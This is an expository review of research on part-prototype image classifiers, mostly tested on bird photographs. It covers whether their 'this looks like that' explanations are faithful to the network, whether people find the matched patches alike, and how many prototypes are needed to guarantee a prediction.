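A transformer trained on whole photographs has not been trained on isolated heads. It might fail on them because they are unfamiliar, even if its evidence about the head normally comes from that region. Removing patches creates unnatural images, just as covering regions with grey rectangles does.

The main evidence against unfamiliarity as the whole explanation is that networks retrained on isolated regions do not fully recover. After retraining, ProtoViT, ProtoPNet and ProtoPFormer remain 29 to 67 percentage points below their original accuracy on the birds. Tomczyk and colleagues also retrained all twelve blocks of Zhu and colleagues' network for 30 epochs, in case retraining four was too few. It reached 76.8%, compared with 80.3% when only four were retrained, because it began to memorise its training photographs.

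For PDiscoFormer the reply is much weaker. Retraining recovers 29 of the 33 points it lost, so its parts contain nearly enough information to identify the species on their own. Some of the recovery may come from tuning layers that PDiscoFormer normally leaves frozen. Still, most of the original drop is not evidence that the parts were uninformative. The recovery doesn't vindicate the original network either, because retraining produces a different one. The original could have used the head patches properly but apparently didn't, since 66% of the evidence for a part remained after the part was removed.

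ProtoViT's tiny regions partly explain its collapse, too. When Tomczyk and colleagues enlarged its parts, its accuracy after retraining rose from 15.4% to 44.8%, which is still 38 points below the original.

Other controls rule out a fault in the procedure. Treating the whole photograph as a single isolated region reproduces the published accuracy of ProtoPNet, ProtoViT and the method of Zhu and colleagues. Blocking attention between regions has the same effect as removing the other patches. As the number of separate regions grows from one to five, the accuracy of Zhu and colleagues' method falls steadily from 87.8% to 56.5%. Cutting the bird into arbitrary compact chunks causes a similar decline, which shows that the loss comes from separating patches rather than from a poor choice of parts. However, unfamiliar fragments would produce the same decline.

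Tomczyk and colleagues accept part of the objection and warn against reading the loss of accuracy as the share of the decision that leaks, because the loss also reflects how unusual the isolated inputs are. The audit is good evidence that these classifiers depend on exchanges between regions, but it doesn't reliably measure how much.

### A classifier made of isolated parts

IsoPartFormer, their alternative, never lets the parts mix in the first place. It divides the bird into six parts without human annotations and sends each part through the transformer separately, with positions measured from the centre of the part. Some evidence may depend on two parts together, such as a dark head above a pale breast, so the network also computes a vector for each pair of parts. With $f_k$ for the vector of part $k$, $f_{uv}$ for that of a pair, and $P_{ck}$ and $Q_{c,uv}$ for the corresponding prototypes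 of species $c$, the logit is

$$z_c=\sum_k s\,w_k\big(\cos(f_k,P_{ck})-1\big)+\frac{s'}{|E|}\sum_{(u,v)\in E}\big(\cos(f_{uv},Q_{c,uv})-1\big)$$

Here $w_k$ is the share of the bird that the part covers, $E$ is the set of pairs, and $s$ and $s'$ are learned scales. A perfect match contributes zero and anything less subtracts from the logit. Suppose the head covers a fifth of the bird, $s$ is 20, and the cosines are 0.9 for clay-coloured sparrow and 0.8 for Brewer's sparrow. The head then contributes −0.4 to the clay-coloured sparrow logit and −0.8 to the Brewer's sparrow logit, so it favours clay-coloured sparrow by 0.4.

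On the bird photographs, the network is right 91.9% of the time, compared with 92.6% for the same design with ordinary attention. Across the bird, car and aircraft photographs, with a large or a smaller transformer, isolation lowers accuracy by 0.7 to 3.2 percentage points. Finding the parts also takes a lot of computation, and the large version needs about 3.5 times as much in total as a single pass of its transformer over the photograph.

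The design's cross-part conflation is exactly zero, and it retains 5.9% of a part's evidence after the part is removed, which comes from the filling colour. Its rank correlation is 0.94. A value this high is almost inevitable, because the terms are separate and removing a part deletes the terms that contain it. The correlation falls short of 1 because the explanation assigns half of each pair's contribution to each of the two parts. When the test replaced pixels instead of removing a part's patches, the correlation was 0.90, compared with 0.31 for the same design with ordinary attention.

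Tomczyk and colleagues replaced one part of a bird with the same part from a bird of the species the classifier ranked second. With ordinary attention, the transplanted part still counted as evidence for the original species in 86% of cases, because the network also used information about the bird from the surrounding patches. With IsoPartFormer, this happened in 3% of cases, and the evidence from the other parts did not change.

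The prototypes in IsoPartFormer are learned vectors that are not projected. A search finds the nearest training parts to show beside them. The design ensures that the evidence comes from the highlighted region, but the prototypes have no source images.

Each term is guaranteed to depend only on its own region only if the division into parts is fixed, because the program that crops and divides the photograph uses the whole image. The shapes of the parts could reveal the species, but when Tomczyk and colleagues blanked out every part and kept only the outlines, the part terms identified 0.7% of the birds, about as many as guessing would. Recomputing the division is more of a problem. When they replaced a part with the average colour and ran the whole program again, the crop moved in 42% of cases and the rank correlation fell from 0.93 to 0.62. Putting the bird on the background of another photograph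 changed 21.5% of the predictions, slightly more than the 18.5% for the version with ordinary attention.

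## Whether the network's similarity is one a person would see

Even if the similarity score for the sparrow's head comes entirely from the pixels of the head, the user still has to accept that the two heads on display are alike. The network learned its vectors to tell species apart, which does not require its similarities to match what people see.

Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, argued that ProtoPNet's explanations are interpretable only if the network gives two patches a high similarity score exactly when a person would find them similar. If one birdwatcher tells another that this head looks like that one, the remark is useful because both see the likeness for the same reasons. If the network measured similarity on a different basis, the user would have to interpret the latent patches.

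The condition is too strong in one respect, because the heads of a clay-coloured sparrow and a Brewer's sparrow look much the same to most people, and a classifier whose similarity judgements matched theirs could not separate the two species. It is also too weak, because a person's judgements and a network's could match on every pair so far for different reasons, such as shape for one and colour for the other, and then differ on the next bird. Hoffmann and colleagues' argument depends on shared reasons, but their experiments test whether the judgements match.

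### Moving a match from the head to the stomach

In one experiment, Hoffmann and colleagues tried to make ProtoPNet report a likeness that nobody would see. They took a correctly classified photograph and a prototype that matched it in a sensible place, such as a head prototype matched to the head. They then searched for slight noise $\delta$ that would lower the similarity scores at the original locations $S$ and raise them at other locations $S'$, for example on the stomach. With $g_{ij}$ for the prototype's similarity score at row $i$ and column $j$, they maximised

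$$\frac{1}{|S'|}\sum_{(i,j)\in S'} g_{ij}(x+\delta)\;-\;\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{(i,j)\in S} g_{ij}(x+\delta)$$

The noise could change each colour value by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255, too little for people to notice. It covered only the patches involved in the match, whereas the later test by Sacha and colleagues changed the pixels outside the box.

Suppose the change lowers the head prototype's score at the head from 3.95 to 1.5 and raises its score at the stomach from 0.5 to 4.2. The prototype's best score rises from 3.95 to 4.2, so it contributes slightly more to the clay-coloured sparrow logit. The predicted species can stay the same even though the explanation now compares the bird's stomach to a head. Hoffmann and colleagues show examples of this for ProtoPNets built on ResNet-18, ResNet-34 and VGG-19, and in all of them the predicted species is correct both before and after the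 change.

They also measured how often such an attack works on 200 correctly classified photographs. For each photograph, they tried to move each of the five highest-scoring prototypes to an arbitrary new location, and counted a success if at least one then scored higher at the new location than at the old one. The attack succeeded for 99.5% of the photographs with ResNet-18 and 93.0% with ResNet-34. This standard is looser than moving a head to a stomach, since a move to a neighbouring location also counts.

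Training on photographs with similar noise lowered the success rates to 34.0% and 27.0%, but it also lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs, from 75.8% to 56.3% for ResNet-18 and from 79.6% to 58.8% for ResNet-34. Such a large loss of accuracy would be hard to justify for the sake of the network's explanations.

Hoffmann and colleagues acknowledge that neural networks in general are vulnerable to noise designed to mislead them. The experiment shows that a high similarity score does not guarantee that two patches look alike, which matters if someone has a reason to tamper with the images. It does not show how often ProtoPNet matches dissimilar patches in ordinary photographs. Baniecki and Biecek's *Birds look like cars* (2025) extends this kind of adversarial analysis to deep networks that are supposed to be interpretable by design.

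### Compression as a hidden sign of the species

The other experiment by Hoffmann and colleagues needs no attacker. They chose 100 of the 200 bird species at random and saved all photographs of those species as JPEG files at 20% quality. JPEG compression discards fine detail and leaves small artefacts that people barely notice. A real dataset could have the same flaw if the photographs of some classes came from a different source.

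After training a ProtoPNet on these photographs, they took a compressed test photograph that it classified correctly and recorded the highest similarity score of any prototype. They then gave the network the original, uncompressed version. In their examples, the score fell sharply, although the two versions look almost identical. The scores did not all shrink in proportion, so different prototypes scored highest. This test avoids the difficulty with lookalike sparrows, because both versions show the same bird and a good classifier has no reason to distinguish them.

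Hoffmann and colleagues illustrate the falling scores with selected photographs and give no average. The accuracies cover the whole test set.

| Network | Trained with half the species compressed: same species compressed at test | Trained with half the species compressed: original test photographs | Trained with random compression: same species compressed at test | Trained with random compression: original test photographs |
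|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 80.2% | 44.8% | 74.7% | 76.3% |
| ResNet-34 | 82.1% | 46.1% | 76.6% | 77.7% |
| VGG-19 | 81.1% | 49.6% | 74.6% | 76.3% |

The accuracies in the first column are higher than those of the same networks trained on ordinary photographs, which were 75.8%, 79.6% and 76.4%. This is probably because the artefacts narrow the choice from 200 species to 100, so removing them leads the network to choose among the wrong 100. If the ResNet-18 version still correctly classified 80% of the photographs of species that were never compressed, it must have been right for fewer than 10% of the others.

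It was reasonable for the network to use the artefacts, because they did indicate the species in the training data. The problem is that the explanation doesn't show that the network used them. A user would see two similar sparrow heads and a high score, and would attribute the score to the markings on the heads.

The remedy for this problem has much smaller drawbacks than the remedy for adversarial noise. Hoffmann and colleagues compressed every training photograph with a probability of 50%, whatever its species, so the artefacts no longer indicated the species. The two accuracies were then nearly equal, and the similarity scores became much less erratic, though not completely stable. But people can correct for compression only if they suspect it. Hoffmann and colleagues do not dispute that prototypes are generally useful. They worry most about medical images, where a strange match is harder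 to recognise than one between a head and a stomach.

### What a match rests on

A person cannot tell from a pair of patches which of their properties made the score high. Two sparrow heads can share a colour, a shape and a pattern of stripes, and the network may have responded to only one of these. In *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020), Nauta, Jutte and colleagues tested which properties mattered by changing one property of a photograph at a time. They shifted the hue, reduced the saturation or contrast, warped the shapes with a wave, or smoothed away the texture.

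With $g_{jk}$ for the similarity score between prototype $j$ and photograph $k$, and $\hat g_{ijk}$ for the score at the same location after changing property $i$, the importance of the property is

$$\phi_{ijk} = g_{jk} - \hat g_{ijk}$$

If the sparrow's head scores 3.95 originally, 3.85 with a different hue and 2.95 with smoothed texture, the importance of hue is 0.1 and that of texture is 1.0, so the match depends mainly on texture.

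Nauta and colleagues describe a prototype in general by averaging these values over all training photographs, weighting each photograph by its original similarity score. Suppose texture has an importance of 1.0 in a photograph that scores 4 and an importance of 0 in one that scores 1. A plain average would be 0.5, but the weighted average is 0.8. Without the weighting, photographs that lack the prototype's pattern could make every property look unimportant.

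They applied the method to a ProtoPNet built on DenseNet-121. One prototype shows a webbed red foot, and a user might expect it to match other webbed feet. Its importance scores are high for hue and low for shape, and its best matches among other species are birds with red feet. Another prototype appears to show a red eye, but its importance score for hue is low. It also matches black-eyed birds, because it responds to light and dark stripes around the eye. A user shown one of those matches without further explanation might think the network had made a mistake.

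Prototypes that look the same to a person can also depend on different image features. Four prototypes for the white pelican all show similar views of the bird, but one depends mainly on shape and contrast, two on hue and one on texture. Without the importance scores, a user would probably think all four were the same evidence.

These scores come from the network's own responses, so they are evidence about faithfulness as well as plausibility. Their accuracy depends on how well each edit isolates its property. Smoothing the texture can also blur a shape, and two properties may matter only in combination. Nauta and colleagues set the strength of each edit so that all five moved the latent patches by the same average distance, but the edits may still differ in strength for any one prototype. They also conclude that importance scores computed from training and test photographs do not differ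 significantly, although the very small p-values they report would normally indicate that the scores do differ.

### Separating colour in the network itself

*LucidPPN* (Pach, Lewandowska and colleagues, 2024) separates colour from the other properties before the network computes any similarities. One branch receives a greyscale version of the photograph. The other receives a small colour version and processes each location alone, so it has no access to shapes or textures. Both branches produce a value between 0 and 1 for each part of each species at every location, and the network multiplies the two values.

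Suppose the head of the new bird gets 0.9 from the grey branch for both sparrow species, while the colour branch gives 0.8 for clay-coloured sparrow and 0.3 for Brewer's sparrow. Multiplying the two branches' scores gives 0.72 and 0.27. The user can see that the head scores higher for clay-coloured sparrow because of colour. For each part, the network takes the highest product anywhere in the photograph, then averages these over the parts to score the species.

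To test how much colour matters, Pach and colleagues changed the hues in the bird photographs while keeping the brightness. PIP-Net's accuracy fell from 83.9% to 53.0%, and LucidPPN's from 81.9% to 71.7%. The grey branch alone stayed at 80.3%. Adding colour therefore improves LucidPPN's accuracy by less than two percentage points, but wrong colours lower it by about ten, because a low colour value can cancel a good match in shape. On photographs of cars, where one model comes in many colours, the colour branch made no difference to accuracy.

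The design guarantees that hue affects only one branch, whereas the method of Nauta and colleagues has to estimate hue's effect. The grey branch still mixes shape, texture and brightness, so a black head and a white head differ there. It can also take in information from other parts of the bird.

In tabular data, the properties already have names, which makes the problem easier. In *Alike Parts*, Karolczak and Stefanowski (2026) explain a classifier's prediction by showing the most similar prototype, one of a few selected training examples, and highlighting the features that matter for both. Their method estimates each feature's importance to the prediction for the new example and to the prediction for the prototype, multiplies the two values, and keeps the features whose product is above average. In an example about apple quality, only ripeness (0.51), sweetness (0.27) and size (0.18) exceed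 the average of 0.14 over all seven features. The method highlights these three for the user to compare, and the user can ignore the apple's weight, crunchiness, juiciness and acidity.

"Alike" here means alike in importance, so in a diabetes example the method highlights age even though the patient and the prototype are at least ten years apart. The classifier in these experiments is a random forest, a large collection of decision trees, which does not compare its input with the prototype when predicting. The prototype is therefore a retrieved example, like the patches that a user of an attention model might look up afterwards. Karolczak and Stefanowski have yet to test whether the highlighting helps people understand a prediction, which they call crucial future work.

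### Does a prototype keep finding the same body part?

Researchers can check one aspect of similarity without asking people to judge each pair. Huang, Xue and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation and Improvement of Interpretability for Self-Explainable Part-Prototype Networks*, use the body parts marked in the bird dataset to test whether a prototype responds to the same part in different photographs. For each photograph $x$ and prototype $p_j$, they find the region where the prototype matches and record which marked parts lie in it. With $C$ kinds of parts, the result is a vector

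$$o^{p_j}(x)\in\mathbb{R}^{C}$$

The consistency score is the percentage of prototypes whose region contains the same part across photographs. With a cut-off of 80%, for example, a prototype is consistent if its region contains the crown in 27 of 30 photographs, but not if it contains the crown in 15 and the tail in the other 15. The stability score is the percentage of prototypes that stay on the same part when someone adds noise to the photograph. This is a milder version of the head-on-stomach experiment, because the noise is not designed to move the match.

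Tan and colleagues split a trained classifier's weights into prototypes and used both scores to compare their method with earlier prototype networks. With three prototypes per class, their consistency was 3.8 to 9.4 percentage points higher than the best earlier result on four networks, and their stability was 11 to 23.7 points higher, also on four networks. Tomczyk and colleagues report the most recent figures, for classifiers built on vision transformers.

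| Classifier | Consistency | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 2.5% | 54.6% |
| ProtoPFormer | 23.4% | 68.0% |
| ProtoViT | 30.0% | 71.5% |
| PDiscoFormer | 49.2% | 70.9% |
| Zhu and colleagues | 63.0% | 79.3% |
| IsoPartFormer | 67.8% | 93.4% |

By this measure, hardly any of ProtoPNet's prototypes match the same part of the bird across photographs. A user who concludes from one photograph that a prototype stands for the head would often be wrong about what it matches in another.

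High consistency doesn't make an explanation faithful. ProtoViT's prototypes are twelve times as likely to be consistent as ProtoPNet's, but its stated contributions are slightly worse at predicting the effect of removing a part. Both scores measure only where a prototype matches, so a prototype that always matches the head could still be responding to compression artefacts there, or to information from the wing.

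### Whether people find the pairs alike

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) reports the first large user study of prototype networks, with nearly 1,000 participants. The study compared ProtoPNet and ProtoTree with two methods that produce heat maps, Grad-CAM and BagNet. In the agreement task, participants saw the explanation for one prediction and said how confident they were that the prediction was correct. The study did not show them the name of the predicted class, so they could not rely on what they already knew about birds.

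Participants found 60% of the explanations for wrong predictions convincing. This shows how easily plausible explanations can mislead, but not that the explanations were unfaithful. If a network misclassifies a sparrow because two heads have similar vectors, a faithful explanation has to show those two heads, and they may well look alike to a person.

Kim and colleagues also asked participants to rate the similarity of the patches that ProtoPNet had matched, and found that their ratings differed from the network's. Most participants still preferred a model with explanations. They would switch to a model without explanations only if it were 6.2 to 10.9 percentage points more accurate, depending on the setting. People may therefore give up accuracy for explanations that do not help them recognise errors.

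Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023), in *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, criticised this study for covering only two prototype networks, both on the same dataset. They objected to its fine rating scale, which people use in different ways, and to its use of ProtoPNet's rectangles, which can include parts of the bird that the network did not match. They also criticised it for hiding the similarity scores and separating the prototypes by class, although ProtoPNet uses all the scores together.

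In their own study, Davoodi and colleagues compared six prototype networks and ACE, a method that groups similar image regions without classifying anything. They used images of birds, cars, and a set of cats and dogs from ImageNet. They replaced the rectangles with outlines around the most active area, and the ratings with simple choices. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, had to pass a qualification test to take part.

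In one task, workers saw two prototypes and chose the one that showed a relevant part of the subject. In another, they saw two pairs, each with a prototype and the region it matched, and chose the pair whose regions were conceptually closer. In either task, they could also answer "both" or "none". The last column of the table comes from a task in which workers guessed the network's answer.

| Method | Prototype acceptable | Prototype and match alike | Network's answer guessed |
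|---|---|---|---|
| TesNet | 95.2% | 43.0% | 92.9% |
| ProtoTree | 89.6% | 35.0% | Not tested |
| ProtoPNet | 65.5% | 40.4% | 96.0% |
| ProtoPool | 61.1% | 31.7% | 48.8% |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 60.3% | 35.0% | 89.9% |
| ACE | 53.3% | 30.6% | Not tested |
| SPARROW | 51.8% | 36.7% | 85.4% |

In the first two columns, nearly all of TesNet's prototypes show a recognisable part of the subject, but workers accepted fewer than half of its matches. A user who checks only whether the prototypes look sensible would miss the poor matches.

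The low figures in the middle column could have several causes. The outlines came from enlarged similarity maps, which do not reliably mark the pixels behind a score, so some matches may look wrong only because the outline is in the wrong place. The standard also seems to have been strict, since ACE groups regions by similarity and still reached only 30.6%. The figures record only how plausible people found the matches, but that matters here because "this looks like that" is a claim about appearance. If most people do not see the likeness, they have not learned from the explanation what the network responded to, even if the score is correct.

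Davoodi and colleagues also noted why a classifier can work well even when its prototypes don't look like the regions they match. A TesNet with only seven prototypes, one for each group of cats and dogs, was right about 88% of the time, although its prototypes looked very unlike the matched regions. Suppose a photograph of a fox has a squared distance of 3 from the fox prototype and 5 from the wolf prototype. Neither is close, but the network still answers correctly because the fox prototype is closer. Training rewards the difference between the distances, but the display can lead a user to think that the fox prototype is a close match.

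### Guessing the network's answer

For the last column, Davoodi and colleagues showed workers a photograph, the ten prototypes with the highest scores, the regions they matched, and the relative strength of each match. A number beside each prototype identified its species. The workers guessed which number the network had chosen, and across 607 such explanations they were right 96.0% of the time for ProtoPNet. Davoodi and colleagues used only photographs for which these ten prototypes were enough to reproduce the network's decision.

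This task measures how well people can predict the model's output, and for ProtoPNet they can do that without looking at the pictures. If seven of the ten prototypes carry the number 14 and have the strongest matches, the answer is probably 14. That explains how workers could guess nearly every answer while accepting only 40.4% of the matches. The result suggests only that people understand how ProtoPNet adds up its evidence, not the evidence itself. ProtoPool did much worse because its prototypes belong to several species at once, so each one came with three numbers.

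Pach and colleagues removed this shortcut in their study of LucidPPN. Sixty online workers, half assigned to LucidPPN and half to PIP-Net, each answered ten questions. They saw the evidence for a network's two most probable species, without numerical scores, and had to say which one it had predicted. They were right 67.9% of the time with LucidPPN and 60.0% with PIP-Net, compared with 50% for guessing. The difference is only just statistically significant (p = 0.044).

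Without scores, people had to judge the likeness themselves, and their success rate was much lower than in the study by Davoodi and colleagues. However, every question used a photograph that both networks had classified correctly. A worker who ignored the network and picked the species that looked more like the bird would have given the same answers as one who understood the network perfectly. The study would have needed photographs that the networks misclassified to distinguish these two workers.

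People could score perfectly on such photographs even if the explanation were unfaithful. If a network always used the branch behind the bird and its explanation always showed the bird's head, people could still learn which heads go with which answers. Their predictions are better evidence of faithfulness when the test includes altered photographs, such as one with the bird's head replaced and the branch unchanged, because people who rely on the head would then predict the wrong answer.

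### Whether the explanations help

The distinction task in *HIVE* tests whether explanations help people find the right answer. Participants saw four possible predictions for one photograph, each with an explanation but no class name, and picked the one they thought was correct. They chose correctly only about 40% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. For ProtoTree, whose full tree has 511 decision points, the task covered only the last two decisions because the whole explanation had overwhelmed people in earlier trials.

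Unlike the agreement task, this one requires people to compare explanations, so they cannot accept each one just because it looks reasonable. A low score could mean that the explanations are unfaithful. It could also mean that they faithfully show evidence too subtle for non-birdwatchers, or that the network had plausible evidence for several species.

Experts might get more from the same kind of explanation. Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, adapted a prototype network to estimate how far along a pregnancy is from an ultrasound image of the fetal head. Ten sonographers made their own estimates in three stages, at least a day apart. They worked first without the model or the usual measurements of the head, then with the model's estimate in view, and finally with both its estimate and its explanation.

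The sonographers' average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 with the model's estimates. Adding explanations reduced it to 14.3 days, but Nicolson and colleagues found that this improvement was not statistically significant. Some sonographers did worse with explanations than without them. The explanations raised the sonographers' confidence but did not change how much they trusted the model or relied on it.

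The study measured help with a real task, and most of that help came from the prediction. With ten participants, it could easily have missed a small benefit from the explanations. Everyone went through the stages in the same order, so practice may also account for some of the improvement. Even a clear benefit would not have shown that the explanations were faithful.

Tomczyk and colleagues compared explanations of different faithfulness in a pilot study with 33 people. Each participant completed three trials per method in each of the two *HIVE* tasks, giving 99 trials per method and task. The middle column of the table shows how often participants chose the network's predicted species as the true one.

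| Explanation | True species chosen from four | Choice matched the network's prediction | Correctness of a single prediction judged rightly |
|---|---|---|---|
| IsoPartFormer | 43.4% | 51.5% | 53.4% |
| Grad-CAM | 40.4% | 38.4% | 64.6% |
| ProtoViT | 39.4% | 46.5% | 54.7% |
| PDiscoFormer | 25.3% | 33.3% | 50.8% |

The last column averages the success rates for correct and wrong predictions, so guessing would give 50%. Participants accepted 76.8% of PDiscoFormer's predictions as correct but recognised only 24.0% of its errors. Kim and colleagues had found the same tendency to believe explanations.

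Asking people to choose the true species tests whether an explanation helps them with the task. IsoPartFormer came first, but its lead over Grad-CAM and ProtoViT could easily be due to chance (p = 0.81 and 0.65). Its lead over PDiscoFormer (p = 0.02) would not be significant after correcting for the six comparisons that Tomczyk and colleagues made. The middle column measures only indirectly how well people can predict the network, because nobody asked them to predict it. The networks were right in about half of the trials, and in those trials a person who recognised the species also matched the prediction.

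IsoPartFormer's explanations are more faithful than ProtoViT's, in that its stated contributions predict the effect of removing a part far better. In a pilot study, this made little difference to how well people did. They chose the true species only four percentage points more often with IsoPartFormer's explanations than with ProtoViT's, and they judged single predictions slightly worse. Tomczyk and colleagues are running a much larger study, which might find a clearer benefit.

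## Whether the displayed prototypes account for the prediction

ProtoPNet adds up the scores of all its prototypes to compute a logit, but a user normally sees only the few with the highest scores. Even if every displayed match comes from the right region and looks convincing, the prototypes not shown may have determined the predicted species.

### One top prototype, two species

Suppose a network has four prototypes, two for each sparrow species. Each has a weight of 1 for its own species and 0 for the other.

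| | Photograph A | Photograph B |
|---|---|---|
| Clay-coloured sparrow head | 4 | 4 |
| Clay-coloured sparrow wing | 2 | 0.5 |
| Brewer's sparrow head | 1 | 3.2 |
| Brewer's sparrow wing | 1 | 2.8 |
| Logit for clay-coloured sparrow | 6 | 4.5 |
| Logit for Brewer's sparrow | 2 | 6 |

The clay-coloured head has the highest score in both photographs, so a display of only the top prototype would be the same for both. But the network classifies A as a clay-coloured sparrow and B as a Brewer's sparrow, so in B the displayed prototype is evidence against the prediction. A program could instead show only prototypes of the predicted species, but then a user looking at B would not learn that a clay-coloured prototype matched better than any of those shown.

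Soria, Chihani and colleagues (2025) give a similar example with penguins in *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks*. The top prototype, a royal penguin's beak, scores 8 in two cases. In one, royal penguin wins 115 to 47. In the other, emperor penguin wins 137 to 115 because the prototypes for its beak and neck patch match better. They call such an explanation misleading because a different input can fit it and receive a different class. They made up the scores, so the example shows that the arithmetic allows this but not how often it happens.

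### Lists of scores that guarantee a prediction

Soria and colleagues propose listing enough similarity scores to rule out every other class, and call such a list an abductive latent explanation. Earlier work on formal explanations looked for a set of pixels that would guarantee the prediction whatever the other pixels contained. Finding such a set for a neural network takes long searches, and because the problem is NP-hard, the time needed can grow very quickly with the size of the network. Starting from the similarity scores avoids this, because only a weighted sum is left to compute.

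Let $E$ be a list of scores for a photograph that the network assigns to class $c$. Let $\phi_E(x')$ be the condition that another input $x'$ has the same listed scores and respects the limits that the list implies for all the others. The list is an abductive latent explanation if

$$\text{for every input } x':\quad \phi_E(x') \;\Rightarrow\; \text{the network assigns } x' \text{ to } c$$

It is subset-minimal if dropping any part of it would break the guarantee.

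The simplest method lists prototypes from the highest score downwards. If the lowest listed score is $m$, every unlisted score must lie between 0 and $m$. For each rival class $k$, the program assumes the unlisted scores that would help the rival most, and computes how far ahead class $c$ would still be:

$$G_k = \sum_{j\in E}(w_{cj}-w_{kj})\,s_j \;+\; m\sum_{j\notin E}\min(0,\;w_{cj}-w_{kj})$$

If no $G_k$ is negative, the list is complete. Otherwise the program adds the next prototype and checks again.

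If only the clay-coloured head is listed for photograph A, both Brewer's prototypes could also score 4, so $G$ is 4 − 8 = −4. Adding the clay-coloured wing limits their scores to 2 each, which raises $G$ to 6 − 4 = 2, so two prototypes are enough. For photograph B, $G$ is −8, −4 and −0.8 with one, two and three prototypes, and becomes positive only with all four. B needs a longer list because its logits are closer together, 1.5 apart compared with 4 for A.

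Two other methods list some of the distances between latent patches and prototypes, and use geometry to bound the distances they leave out. Suppose the latent patch on the sparrow's head is 0.14 from the clay-coloured head prototype, and that prototype is 0.6 from the Brewer's head prototype. By the triangle inequality, the patch must be between 0.46 and 0.74 from the Brewer's prototype, which puts its score there between 1.04 and 1.74. If that range is narrow enough, the methods can leave the patch's distance from the Brewer's prototype off the list.

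The third method treats each listed distance as the radius of a sphere around a prototype. The latent patch lies where the spheres meet, and a smaller ball encloses that intersection. If two prototypes are 5 apart and the patch is 3 from one and 4 from the other, the ball has a radius of 2.4. The distance from the patch to any third prototype can then differ by at most 2.4 from the distance between that prototype and the ball's centre. With both geometric methods, the program adds distances until the prediction is certain, then goes through them and removes each one that can be dropped without losing that certainty.

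### How long the lists are

Soria and colleagues trained one ProtoPNet on each of seven datasets, starting with ten prototypes per class. The table shows the average number of prototypes the first method had to list.

| Dataset | Prototypes at the start | List for correct predictions | List for wrong predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 100 | 8.8 | None sampled |
| CIFAR-10 | 100 | 36.9 | 61.9 |
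| CIFAR-100 | 1,000 | 867.6 | 940.8 |
| Oxford Flowers | 1,020 | 193.6 | 525.5 |
| Oxford Pets | 370 | 67.9 | 122.8 |
| Stanford Cars | 1,960 | 12.3 | 140.6 |
| CUB-200-2011 (birds) | 2,000 | 217.0 | 352.0 |

Except for the handwritten digits, the averages all exceed ten, the usual length of a ProtoPNet explanation. Soria and colleagues conclude that nearly all the usual explanations for these networks are misleading, but the averages don't quite support this. The average for cars is 12.3, yet most of the lists could still be shorter than ten. The method also considers every combination of scores within the limits, including some that no photograph could produce. A display that fails the check lacks a guarantee, but only a real input that fits the display and receives another class would prove it misleading.

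The geometric methods did well on CIFAR-10, where the triangle inequality needed an average of 6.6 distances for a correct prediction. The CIFAR-10 network reduces each picture to a single latent patch. The bird network has 49 patches, and its lists averaged 671 distances for correct predictions. For wrong predictions, the lists contained all 98,000 distances the network computes. The ball method did not finish within two days on several of the datasets with larger pictures.

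Wherever there were wrong predictions to test, they needed longer lists than correct ones, and Soria and colleagues suggest using list length as a sign of uncertainty. Wrong predictions likely need longer lists because close logits require long lists, as in photograph B, and wrong predictions probably have close logits more often. But a program can read the gap between the top two logits without building a list, and the experiments do not show that list length is a better warning than that gap.

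### Other ways of measuring similarity

*Beyond L2* (Soria, Grastien and colleagues, August 2026) extended the method to networks that do not use ordinary distances. Listing the highest scores works for any of these networks if the lowest possible score is known, which is 0 for ProtoPNet and −1 for cosine similarity. The geometric methods need more work.

The angles between vectors satisfy the triangle inequality, although their cosine similarities do not. If a latent patch is 30 degrees from one prototype, and a second prototype is 50 degrees from the first, the patch is between 20 and 80 degrees from the second, so their cosine similarity is between 0.17 and 0.94. For prototypes with a Gaussian spread, the program converts each score into an ordinary distance, applies the ball method and converts the result back into a score. ProtoPool subtracts a prototype's average score over the photograph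 from its maximum score, so the program has to calculate bounds on both.

In PIP-Net, the channel values at each location add up to 1, so listing a high value limits the others at that location. Most of the output weights are zero and none are negative, so the program can also begin by listing every channel with a nonzero weight for the predicted species, which gives that species' exact logit. Suppose that logit is 5, and Brewer's sparrow has three unlisted channels with a weight of 2 each. Together they could contribute up to 6, so the prediction is not yet certain. Listing one of them with its actual value of 0.1 lowers the maximum to 4.2 and rules out Brewer's sparrow.

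The table gives the average number of prototypes when the program lists the highest scores first. The ProtoPNets are newly trained, so their numbers differ from the 2025 numbers.

| Network | Birds | Flowers | Pets |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 314 | 199 | 99 |
| ProtoPNet with Gaussian prototypes | 95 | 257 | 63 |
| TesNet | 58 | 295 | About 16 |
| ProtoPool | 67 | Not trained | Not trained |
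| PIP-Net | 18 | 135 | 131 |

No design has the shortest lists on all three datasets. List lengths also vary widely between photographs. PIP-Net's lists for birds have an average length of 18 and a standard deviation of 38, so a few very long lists probably raise the average.

The order of listing also affects the length of the list. On pets, starting with the channels that have a weight for the predicted class shortened PIP-Net's average list from 131 to 30, because the program could skip channels that score highly but are irrelevant to that class. On birds, it made the lists about twelve times longer. The geometric methods were impractical on birds. The ball method took about 41 minutes per photograph for ProtoPNet, compared with one second for listing the highest scores, and both geometric methods did not finish in the time allowed for TesNet and the Gaussian network.

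### Can a list of 300 prototypes explain anything?

Few readers would compare 314 pairs of patches. Soria and colleagues agree that such lists are arguably unreadable, but regard the length as a finding about the networks. If guaranteeing a prediction takes hundreds of prototypes, a display of ten leaves unspecified much that could have changed it.

This reply is fair, but a long list does not mean that hundreds of prototypes supported the prediction. Many are listed only because they lower the limit $m$ and so rule out high scores for rival species. A weaker check, which sets all unlisted scores to zero and tests whether the network would still choose the same species, gives shorter lists. Davoodi and colleagues used a similar check to select photographs for their user study. Photograph A passes the weaker check with one prototype instead of two, and B with three instead of four.

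A narrower question can also shorten the list. A birdwatcher who only wants to know why the network predicted clay-coloured rather than Brewer's sparrow needs a guarantee against one alternative instead of all 199. The list for that guarantee is never longer than the full one and might be much shorter for many photographs. Soria and colleagues did not report such lists.

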